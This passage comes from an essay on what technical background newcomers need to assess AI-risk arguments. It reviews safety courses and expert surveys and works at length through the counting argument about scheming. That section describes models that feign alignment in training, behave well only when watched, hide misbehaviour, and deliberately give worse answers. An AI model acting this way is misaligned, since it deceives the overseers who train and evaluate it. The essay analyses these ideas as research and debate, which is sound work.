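There is also a case for a longer engineering course. A commenter on Nanda's advice noted that newcomers sometimes build on highly technical methods without the background to understand their limitations, and thought that experience of training models on many processors was hard to get and valuable to employers. A doctorate in another subject doesn't replace this knowledge. Twelve of the 26 people who finished ARENA in summer 2026 held or were working towards doctorates, some in fields such as epidemiology and particle physics, but the group's average self-rating in reinforcement learning at the start was 3 out of 10.

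Nanda objects to in-depth study only when it comes before the first project. A person who isn't sure about research loses very little by following his plan for a month, but someone who already knows they want to train large models has a better reason to take the longer course.

### Requirements for judging arguments, research and policy

| Aim | Course or advice | Technical knowledge at the start | Where the technical basics come |
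|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the arguments | MAIA | None | Two optional hours before the first session |
| Judging the arguments, policy | Hendrycks, textbook | None | Second chapter, after an overview of the risks |
| Research, technical policy | BlueDot Impact, 30-hour course | Basics of how language models work | Two hours beforehand, with a strategy course recommended |
| Research | Nanda's advice | Python, introductory machine learning | First month |
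| Research | Woodside, student programme | No machine learning | First five weeks |
| Research | ARENA | Good Python, a coding test | Optional first week |

Courses for future researchers differ most in how much technical knowledge they require. The Introduction to ML Safety takes only about five hours a week, but *Skill up in ML for AI safety* lists deep learning, multivariate calculus, and either linear algebra or statistics as prerequisites. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* explains that the organisers built it for people who already had a background in machine learning. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Course*, an earlier course for much the same careers, said that such skills were not hard prerequisites.

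The required subjects have changed as well. RAISE's older *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* mostly taught set theory, computability and logic, because MIRI's research relied on them. Its organisers planned to add machine learning later. The course would have prepared a student well for MIRI's research but poorly for most of the field's current work. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any long list of prerequisites without a stated purpose.

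The technical knowledge needed for policy work depends on the job. MAIA's governance session covers liability law, export controls and rules based on computing power, and requires no more background than its other sessions. BlueDot Impact recommends the same 30-hour course to engineers and to people who want to advise regulators on technical questions, arguing that government institutes need staff who understand the systems they regulate. An official could learn from either course what the stages of a model's training contribute, but would need something closer to ARENA's week on testing to judge whether a company's safety tests are any good.

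### Completion, scores and jobs

Of the 104 students in Woodside's programme, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Eight of the dropouts said the content was harder or took more time than expected, and eight had plagiarised. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports similar figures for BlueDot, where 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. Judges rated 56% of those projects as high quality, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project. ARENA lost only one of the 27 people who started in summer 2026, but it had chosen them from a large pool and provided housing.

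Test results are scarcer, but Woodside says that students mostly did well on a final exam. He found no significant link between their grades and earlier machine learning courses, advanced mathematics or a previous reading group on AI safety, and these factors didn't predict who would drop out either. This is mildly encouraging for beginners, though with about a hundred students the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

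ARENA relies on self-ratings to measure what participants learn. Their average ratings rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing language models. Participants probably learned a lot in five weeks of full-time work, but the ratings measure confidence as well as skill.

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that, of the 342 people it accepted in 2022, 18 already worked on AI safety and 123 did about two years later. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%. It also admits that in 2022 it didn't know who attended the sessions or did the reading, so some of the 123 may have learned very little from the course.

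Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these people would have found such jobs anyway. Of the 105 who moved into the field, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in it. BlueDot therefore credits the course with only the other 20, and in one place says only that most of those 20 would otherwise be doing something else. If 20 is right, 103 of the 342, or 30%, would have been working on AI safety without taking the course. The estimate is based on people's old plans and survey answers, and small errors in it would change the result a lot. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each person who entered the field, or £7,500 for each person who entered because of the course.

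ARENA's 2026 figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the programme ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. ARENA acknowledges this and counts two hiring processes that started as a direct result of the programme. It could get a rough comparison by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place, who would be similar to the participants in skill and motivation, though not perfectly.

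Even a good comparison of careers wouldn't show whether these courses help people judge the risk arguments. In Woodside's survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. That could be because the arguments are good or because the reading was one-sided. Woodside says he should have included more counterarguments, such as Grace's.

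### Whether a few hours is enough

A sceptic could say that a short background gives people confidence without the ability to check anything. After two hours of video, a person can explain gradient descent to a friend and may feel qualified to judge whether a model is likely to deceive its makers. Before the videos, they would have known they weren't qualified to judge that.

Some evidence supports this worry. Jones found that most interviewed participants could recall the gist of the main safety techniques, but he thought the course was only doing an "okay, but not excellent" job of building skills such as reaching a reasoned judgement from information. After its winter 2026 programme, ARENA asked participants how well they had judged their own knowledge at the start. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it and judged it about right. In the summer group, only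 two said they had overestimated it. Neither group consisted of beginners, who may be worse at judging their own knowledge.

Defenders of a short background reply that its purpose is more modest. MAIA offers Week 0 so that time in later sessions isn't spent explaining what a neural network is. Knowing what a loss is also lets people ask an expert better questions, such as whether training ever rewarded the behaviour in dispute. Most people who read about AI risk will never take a five-week course, so without a two-hour introduction they would probably get no technical background.

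This reply works only if people know the limits of their knowledge, and a course can teach them that. With two hours of background and a little help, a participant can follow the design of an experiment such as the one by Højmark and colleagues, but can't judge whether it rules out other explanations. A discussion leader could ask the group which parts of the result they can assess and which they are taking on trust.

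## A test case: the counting argument about scheming

The counting argument about scheming is a good test of how much technical knowledge helps a reader. It concludes that ordinary training would probably produce a model that only pretends to share its makers' aims, and anyone can follow its premises. The best-known objection comes from experiments on neural networks. People on both sides know the technology well, so their disagreement also shows what that knowledge doesn't settle.

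### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), while he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He lists three things a schemer needs. It has to understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It has to care about something beyond the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. And it has to expect that scoring well now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AI systems.

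Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model could score well because it wants gold coins. It could want round gold objects, if the only ones it ever meets in training are coins. It could want the reward itself. Or it could want something unrelated, such as as many paperclips as possible over all of time, and collect coins because models that score well are more likely to end up with power. Only the last of these is a schemer. The strict version of the argument then goes like this:

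1. To score well without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as coins, something very close to coins, or reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it the same reason to score well.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

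Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because the last step follows only if training is about equally likely to produce any of the models that score well. Almost every arrangement of car parts fails to be a car, but factories still build cars. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have gone to a Mexican one because he prefers the food.

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. On this argument, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training wouldn't select one. He admits that this is "not especially principled". He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has had ordinary pretraining followed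 by RLHF on varied, long, real-world tasks. He says this number comes from his gut.

He also doubts that scheming would work as well as the second step requires. He imagines stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn a fortune for charity, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking bricks. By the end he may be obsessed with bricks, or want to support a different charity. A schemer has the same problem, because gradient descent keeps changing it while it schemes. If its goal wouldn't survive training anyway, it has less reason to scheme.

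### The same argument about addition

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered with a parody. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but one that has only memorised its training data can do almost anything on new data. By the counting argument's reasoning, more networks memorise than do well on new data, so training should produce one that memorises.

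One-digit addition shows how lopsided this count is. There are 100 questions, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18. Suppose a network has learned the right answers to 80 of the questions. A function that fits those 80 examples can give any of the 19 answers to each of the other 20 questions, so the number of functions that fit is

19²⁰ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Only one of these functions gets every question right. A function picked at random from this collection would get about one of the 20 new questions right on average, and only about one in 54 million would get at least half right.

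Belrose and Pope use a real experiment, in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network on addition with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million questions and 19,999 possible answers. The training data contained only 992 of the questions, or about one in 100,000, so the number of functions that fit them is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

This number has more than 430 million digits. The proportion of these functions that get more than half of the new questions right is so small that a high-precision mathematics program rounded it to zero. Yet the trained networks generalise to new questions.

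Researchers used to take this kind of reasoning seriously. A popular textbook from 2006 used the example of fitting a curve to a set of points. Infinitely many curves pass exactly through all the points, and almost all of them predict the next point terribly. If training picked at random among the functions that fit the data, larger networks should do worse on new data because they can represent more of these functions. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, as long as developers adjust the training settings to the width.

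The parody succeeds against the strict argument. Carlsmith considers a case with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. In the addition experiment, the number of functions that fit is about 2 to the power of 1.4 billion, and training still finds one that generalises. So we can infer very little about the result from even an enormous majority, unless we also know how training selects.

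### Solutions that training avoids

One possible explanation is that networks can't represent the bad functions. This is true of very small networks, which have too few parameters to memorise examples. Suppose a network's output is u times the first number, plus v times the second, plus c. If it fits the 80 one-digit examples exactly, u and v must be 1 and c must be 0, so it also answers the other 20 questions correctly.

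An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, described by Belrose and Pope, rules this explanation out for larger networks. With ordinary training, a network that sorted examples into two classes got all its training examples right and 98.5% of new ones. The researchers also trained networks with an extra term in the loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training examples right, but less than 53% of examples that had played no part in the training, when guessing would get 50%.

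Belrose and Pope add that the poisoned networks usually have parameters quite close to those of the good network. They illustrate this with a picture that reduces a space of very many dimensions to two, which can distort distances a great deal. The accuracy figures are better evidence. They show that the network could have fitted the training data and still failed on everything else, and that ordinary training avoided this.

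The experiment also gives some reason to worry, because one extra term in the loss was enough to produce a network that looked perfect on its training data and was useless elsewhere. Nobody would add that term when training a commercial model, but developers can reward the wrong thing by accident. Carlsmith expects careless human feedback to reward models for appearing more aligned than they are.

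Ordinary training avoids the bad solutions because of its inductive bias. This bias can even favour a solution that fits the data slightly worse, just as scientists sometimes prefer a simple theory to a complicated one that fits better. One known bias is towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes little. Addition is like this, because raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the answer by 1. But the output of a function that has memorised 80 sums can jump from 3 to 17 between neighbouring questions.

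Training doesn't always favour the solution the developers want. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, a commenter describes a program trained to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right rather than collect the coin. "Go right" is a simple rule, and it fitted the training data as well as the intended one. The researchers fixed the problem by moving the coin to random places in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes.

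The commenter finds this encouraging, since a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted the new data and the program learned none of them. But the researchers could fix the problem because they knew in which situations the two rules would lead to different behavior. This would be much harder with a schemer, which would behave well whenever it expected its makers to be checking.

### Schemers and memorisers

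A network that has memorised its sums fails on new questions, but a schemer wouldn't, because it has the same reason to answer well whether or not the question was in its training data. Networks do well on new data of the same kind, which is evidence against memorisers but doesn't distinguish schemers from honest models. This is the parody's main weakness as an argument against scheming.

Belrose and Pope think their criticism also defeats the hazy argument. They point out that there seemed to be lots of ways for a network to memorise, and that it would have been a mistake to put much weight on this. Carlsmith replied that doing so might have been quite reasonable before anyone had looked at what trained networks do. He thinks that to use the parody's failure as evidence against scheming, you would need to identify the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it.

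Belrose and Pope do briefly suggest some properties. A schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it could get away with something, which seems to conflict with the bias towards functions that change little. But a useful language model already has to change its whole answer when someone adds the word "not" to a question, so this bias can't be strong enough to rule out scheming. They also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. This argument was stronger before developers trained models to write out long reasoning. A model can now use what it has written as input for the next step, so the whole chain doesn't have to fit into a single pass through the network.

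Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming is "perhaps 0.1% or less". But showing that an argument is bad only removes a reason to believe its conclusion. Going from Carlsmith's 25% to 0.1% means going from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 1 to 999. Dividing the odds by 333 requires strong evidence that training works against schemers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since Carlsmith assumes a capable, goal-directed model and Belrose and Pope are considering future AI systems in general. But their brief remarks about inductive bias don't come close to justifying such a low number for the models Carlsmith considers.

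### Counting parameter settings

The most technical reply came from Evan Hubinger, whose earlier work on scheming is a major source for Carlsmith. According to Turner's 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Hubinger agreed that it's a mistake to count functions. He said his own arguments had always counted either parameter settings or the possible programs in an idealised theory of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs.

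The distinction matters because many different settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network's parameters are 20 on/off switches. A rule for addition uses 5 of them, and the other 15 have no effect, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings all give the same function. Memorising the training data takes 12 switches, and the other 8 determine the answers to new questions. This gives 2⁸ = 256 different memorising functions, each produced by one setting. Memorising functions therefore outnumber the addition rule by 256 to 1, but 128 times as many settings produce the rule as produce memorisation.

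Counting settings therefore gives the right prediction about addition, at least in this example, so the parody doesn't refute this kind of counting argument. Counting also shows that a simple solution has an advantage because it leaves more of the network free to vary.

Its prediction about schemers is less clear. Suppose a model has 20 switches left after everything else it needs. An honest model uses 10 of them to specify the intended goal, so the other 10 are free and have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. A schemer can have any goal, so it doesn't matter how those first 10 are set, but it needs some switches for the extra reasoning that leads from its own goal to behaving well in training. If this takes 4 switches, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 settings for schemers, which outnumber honest models by 64 to 1. If it takes 12, there are only 2⁸ = 256, and honest models outnumber schemers by 4 to 1.

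So the result depends on whether specifying the intended goal takes up more of the network than doing the extra reasoning. Carlsmith, who also considers the time this reasoning takes, guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He points out that every capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so an honest model's goal only has to refer to concepts it already has. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, however, argues that any system powerful enough to worry about can already plan and deceive, so scheming would require little extra.

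Turner accepts that an argument about parameter settings would be better than one about functions, but he doesn't think anyone can make it yet. Hubinger agrees that researchers don't understand the space of settings well enough. Turner therefore doesn't see how Hubinger's arguments could have been about settings all along. If they were about the idealised theory, he considers them irrelevant, because that theory isn't about neural networks. He adds that some arguments can't be rescued, and he sees no reason to assume this one can.

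Turner is right that nobody has done the count for a real network. The switches are useful for showing what the count would depend on, but I could choose numbers for them that favour either side. Even a complete count might not settle the question, because gradient descent follows a path from a particular starting point. Carlsmith discusses other routes to scheming for this reason. A model might pick up a long-term goal because it happened to help with early tasks, and start scheming only once it understood its situation. Refuting the counting argument would leave that possibility open.

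### What there is to count

Counting possible goals also assumes that goals are the right things to count. Belrose and Pope say that many people imagine an AI system as an engine for achieving goals with a separate slot for the goal, so that one could replace "help people" with "make paperclips" without changing anything else. They think trained networks are more likely to contain many habits triggered by different situations, which people may or may not choose to describe as a goal.

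Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans, a second program estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it could choose from an enormous number of plans, they expect it would pick something silly, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. That plan would get a very low estimate because it exploits the second program's mistakes, without serving any larger aim. So although the system might seem to have the goal of avoiding lawsuits, they don't expect it to do something like blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

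The example shows that a part of a system can have an objective that the whole system doesn't pursue flexibly, but not that this is true of every system. Carlsmith also expects goals in neural networks to be messy, and thinks this makes some routes to scheming less likely. He assumes that the model makes plans to achieve objectives and asks what follows. We can't learn how many future systems will fit that assumption by counting goals.

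The remaining objection has nothing to do with neural networks. The strict counting argument relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely when nothing is known to favour one over another. But there is often more than one way to divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, illustrates this with an old puzzle, Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a straight line is drawn across the circle at random. What is the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle?

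If we choose the two ends of the line at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the midpoint of the line at random from the whole area of the circle, the answer is 1/4. Each method seems fair, and the question has no single answer until we say how to choose the line. Similarly, a statement about "most possible goals" doesn't mean much without explaining how training arrives at one.

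The post argues, against Belrose and Pope, that counting arguments provide some evidence, but that they should count for less the further they are from how developers really train AI systems. In the discussion, its author gives the example of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of those animals would have legs, and most would be blobs of brain. But evolution doesn't choose at random, and legs turned out to be useful. A critic replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, and the author answered that this was a counting argument about counting arguments.

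### Models that developers train to act

Turner's claim covers only pretraining with light RLHF. His worries include people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, and competition pushing businesses to automate their decisions.

Carlsmith's 25% is for a different kind of training, on long and varied tasks in the real world, so the two of them could both be right. A reader who noticed only that one was worried and the other was not would probably look for a mistake in one of their arguments.

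The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks, which makes them closer to the models Carlsmith had in mind. He thinks this kind of training makes scheming more likely, because a model that has learned to pursue a goal over a long period may end up with a goal that extends beyond the training episode. He suggests training on shorter tasks as a fairly simple way to lower the risk. Developers have mostly done the opposite, because models that can work for hours are more useful.

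The tests of o3 described earlier are good evidence for one of his three requirements, that a model understands its situation. Among the cases of cheating, Claude Mythos's deliberately worse answer comes closest to scheming, because the model was hiding something. But a model can hide its cheating on a single task without any goal beyond that task.

None of these results shows that a model behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. They fit at least as well with a model that wants the reward itself, which Carlsmith doesn't count as a schemer. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish the two, because a schemer in training would also do whatever it thought the grader rewarded. Another experiment could offer the model a reward for something that would ruin a schemer's plans, such as revealing its own hidden misbehaviour. A model that only wanted reward should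 accept, while a schemer might refuse or confess to something minor.

Good results are also hard to interpret. Turner says that if we don't have to expect scheming, we can rely much more on experiments with future systems. That is true, but it means our trust in a reassuring test should depend partly on how likely we thought scheming was beforehand. The problem is worse if a model can recognise when it is being tested. If researchers could reliably read a model's aims from its parameters, they would depend much less on its behaviour.

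### What the technical knowledge changed

A careful reader with no technical background could find the gap in the strict argument. The restaurant example is enough to show it, and Bertrand's paradox needs only school geometry. But this reader wouldn't know whether the gap mattered in practice. The addition experiment shows that training doesn't pick more or less at random among the solutions that fit, although the textbook example from 2006 might suggest that it does. A person who has watched a few hours of introductory video can understand why this result matters.

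The same background helps a reader see that counting functions and counting settings can give opposite answers. Without it, a newcomer could easily conclude from the titles of the two 2024 essays that experts had refuted the case for scheming. Someone who had read only Carlsmith's four steps might be just as confident that schemers were the likely result.

More study doesn't do much to settle the question. Carlsmith, Belrose, Pope, Hubinger and Turner all know what an inductive bias is, and they still disagree about whether training would favour schemers. To settle it, they would need to know how much of a large network it takes to represent an honest goal or a dishonest plan, and how reinforcement learning on long tasks changes this. Turner thinks anyone who understood networks well enough to work that out could probably make a fundamental contribution to the theory of deep learning.

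## Do people who know more machine learning worry less?

If argument doesn't settle a question like scheming, a newcomer may look instead at what people who understand neural networks believe, as both sides encourage. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter claimed that deep knowledge of deep learning and neuroscience makes a person somewhat less susceptible to many of the arguments for catastrophe. Another replied that surveys suggest the opposite, because most people outside the field don't expect AI to end the world, while experts' average estimate of the probability is often above 10%.

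They were relying on the same survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, about the future of AI. Their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 14%, but the median was 5%. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 52% would produce the same mean and median, because one very high answer can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. The first commenter's own estimate was about 5%, so this commenter counted the typical researcher as a fellow optimist.

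We can't test the claim with either figure, because neither compares people who know more with people who know less. The commenter was thinking of a much smaller group, the handful of LessWrong users they considered well read in both deep learning and neuroscience. Those users mostly gave lower probabilities than Yudkowsky, but he thinks catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods. Someone who put the probability at 60% would still count as evidence for the claim.

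### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field came closer to a test by asking people what they knew as well as what they believed. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers. The 111 who responded rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

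Most of them knew little of the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 23% knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) that well. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right, because 37% said they knew at least a little about it.

People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate the catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew the term scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

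The link is weak. At a correlation of −0.23, familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared is 0.053). With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.05. Field also compared many pairs of answers, and a few weak links would appear by chance. The gap between 15% and 41% is wide, but it comes from a small group. The 15% is about 4 people out of 26, and about 11 would have agreed if that group had answered like everyone else.

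Some of those 26 were almost certainly AI safety researchers, who know the terms because of their work. Field gives their share of the sample as 9.3%, which matches 8 people out of 86 but no whole number out of 111, so many respondents probably never stated their occupation. Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Their average ratings of the nine statements are all multiples of one seventh, such as 1.29 and 4.71, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average for the statement about turning AI systems off was 1.29, which is too low for any of the seven to have agreed. If all seven knew scalable oversight, then 4 of the other 19 people who knew it agreed, or 21%. That is still about half the figure for people who didn't know the term, so the safety researchers explain only part of the gap.

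People may instead have learned the terms because they were already worried. Someone who finds AI risk alarming is more likely to read about it, and so to come across "instrumental convergence", than someone who finds it silly. A survey that measures knowledge and opinion at the same time can't show which came first. Respondents could also accept the idea without being familiar with the term. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. These add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the sample must belong to both groups.

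### What Field's machine-learning questions measured

Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts. The LessWrong commenter would have predicted this, but the questions were badly suited to testing the commenter's claim. Nobody was unfamiliar with "machine learning algorithms", and only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes or a no. These two items could still separate people who knew a little from people who knew a lot. But more than 40% had at most heard of each of the other two, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, so those items divided the sample more sharply. Empirical risk minimisation is the formal name for choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training data. Markov random fields describe how neighbouring variables, such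 as the pixels of an image, depend on one another.

A person can know both of these from a statistics course and know nothing about transformers or RLHF. The reverse is also common. For example, Karpathy's students learn to minimise an average loss in the first few hours and may never hear the formal name. The answers are also self-ratings, so they partly measure confidence. A better questionnaire would ask people to solve short problems, such as deciding whether an answer with a reward of 0.9 becomes more or less likely when the average reward is 0.95.

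The groups differed more clearly on how far current methods can go. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 3.57 to the statement that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, while academics gave it 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Of all respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone can understand very well how networks learn and still hold that view, and they can drop it after seeing a new model without learning anything more about training.

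### Four short readings

Field's survey also included an experiment. Participants rated the statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarising the worry about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's older essay on dangerous technologies, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which gives a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI that doesn't mention AGI or human extinction.

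Readers became very slightly more concerned on average, but Field couldn't tell whether the readings had caused the change. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Some made criticisms of the assigned text that were unrelated to training, such as that you can't assume a trend on a graph will continue.

This is the only part of the survey that could show an effect of reading, because it assigned the texts at random. Field takes the small changes as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. But only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, so an average change of half a point on the five-point scale could easily have gone undetected. The texts also took less than five minutes to read, and few people would expect even an open-minded graduate student in machine learning to change their mind about catastrophe in that time.

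The experiment also could not show whether technical knowledge changes how people respond to arguments about risk, which is what newcomers want to know. All of its participants had already studied or worked in machine learning, and none of the four texts explained how neural networks learn. It tested only whether the arguments change the views of people who already have technical knowledge.

### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

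The objections that Field turned into statements came from interviews by Vael Gates, who spoke to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the 97, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The researchers were split on both of the arguments Gates put to them, that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

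Some of their reasons show that people can know a technology well and still judge an argument about it too quickly. A common objection to the second argument was that designers would choose a loss function that didn't create such an incentive. They would no doubt try, but a loss function doesn't determine what a network does in situations unlike its training data. Even the toy network with two parameters shows this, and everyone Gates interviewed would have known it about ordinary networks. Other objections had little to do with deep learning, such as that humans have alignment problems too, or that companies would test a system before releasing it.

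When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Almost everyone replied to the follow-up, so the result doesn't come only from the most enthusiastic. Still, people may have wanted to be polite to someone they had enjoyed talking to, and a lasting effect on their beliefs doesn't necessarily mean more worry. There was also no comparison group, and watching the technology improve in the months before the follow-up in the summer of 2022 may have changed the researchers' views too.

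These researchers had studied machine learning before they discussed the risk arguments at length. If technical knowledge made people much harder to persuade, fewer of them would probably have reported a lasting effect. But the interviews can't show what would have happened if they had encountered the arguments at 18 and studied neural networks afterwards. They might have ended up more worried, or dismissed the subject before they knew enough to discuss it.

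Gates also found that researchers who thought the arguments were valid were quite likely to expect AGI at some point. This fits Field's result about current methods, since in both studies what people thought AI would be able to do went along with how seriously they took the risk. Knowing how backpropagation works isn't enough to determine whether or when AGI will arrive.

### What published researchers estimate

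The AI Impacts surveys are much larger. Katja Grace, whose statement of the basic case appeared earlier, has led all four and defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), most questions stay the same from one survey to the next, so the answers are fairly comparable over time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers. The newest survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes them in detail.

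The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. On a measure combining three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

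| Group | When | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors, "extremely bad" outcome | Mid-2022 | 5% | 14% |
| Machine-learning authors, extinction or loss of power | October 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Machine-learning authors, extinction or loss of power | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Audience before a public event at Harvard, nearly the same question | At least two years after the 2023 survey | 40–60% | 50.5% |

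These surveys refute a strong version of the commenter's claim. Nearly everyone who publishes at these conferences knows how gradient descent works, and about half of those who responded put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more. The surveys don't refute the weaker claim that more knowledge tends to lower people's estimates, because they include almost nobody without that knowledge to compare with.

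The rise from 5% to 10% can't be due to researchers knowing less machine learning than the year before. They may have been reacting to better models. Over the same year, their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. But that estimate had moved further between 2022 and 2023, from 2059 to 2047, and the median probability of the worst outcomes didn't change. Different people also answer each time, so some of the rise could come from who chose to respond.

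The Harvard audience in the last row of the table was far more worried than the researchers, but that may not support the commenter's view. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference largely to the kind of people who choose to attend an event about AI risk, though the wording also differed slightly and the technology had advanced. The researchers who answered Grace's team were self-selected too, since about 90% of the people invited didn't respond. Portfolio notes that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

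It is also unclear how much expertise in machine learning helps with forecasting. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The two outcomes are much the same, so it's hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey. If the wording of a question about dates can change the answer by half a century, wording may also affect answers about extinction.

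How worried AI researchers seem depends on the question they are asked. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about false information. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

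### Equally expert people who disagree

Some of the best-informed people disagree widely about AI risk, which averages don't show. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio, who is quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, has compared the present course to playing Russian roulette with humanity. LeCun, according to Field, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1%.

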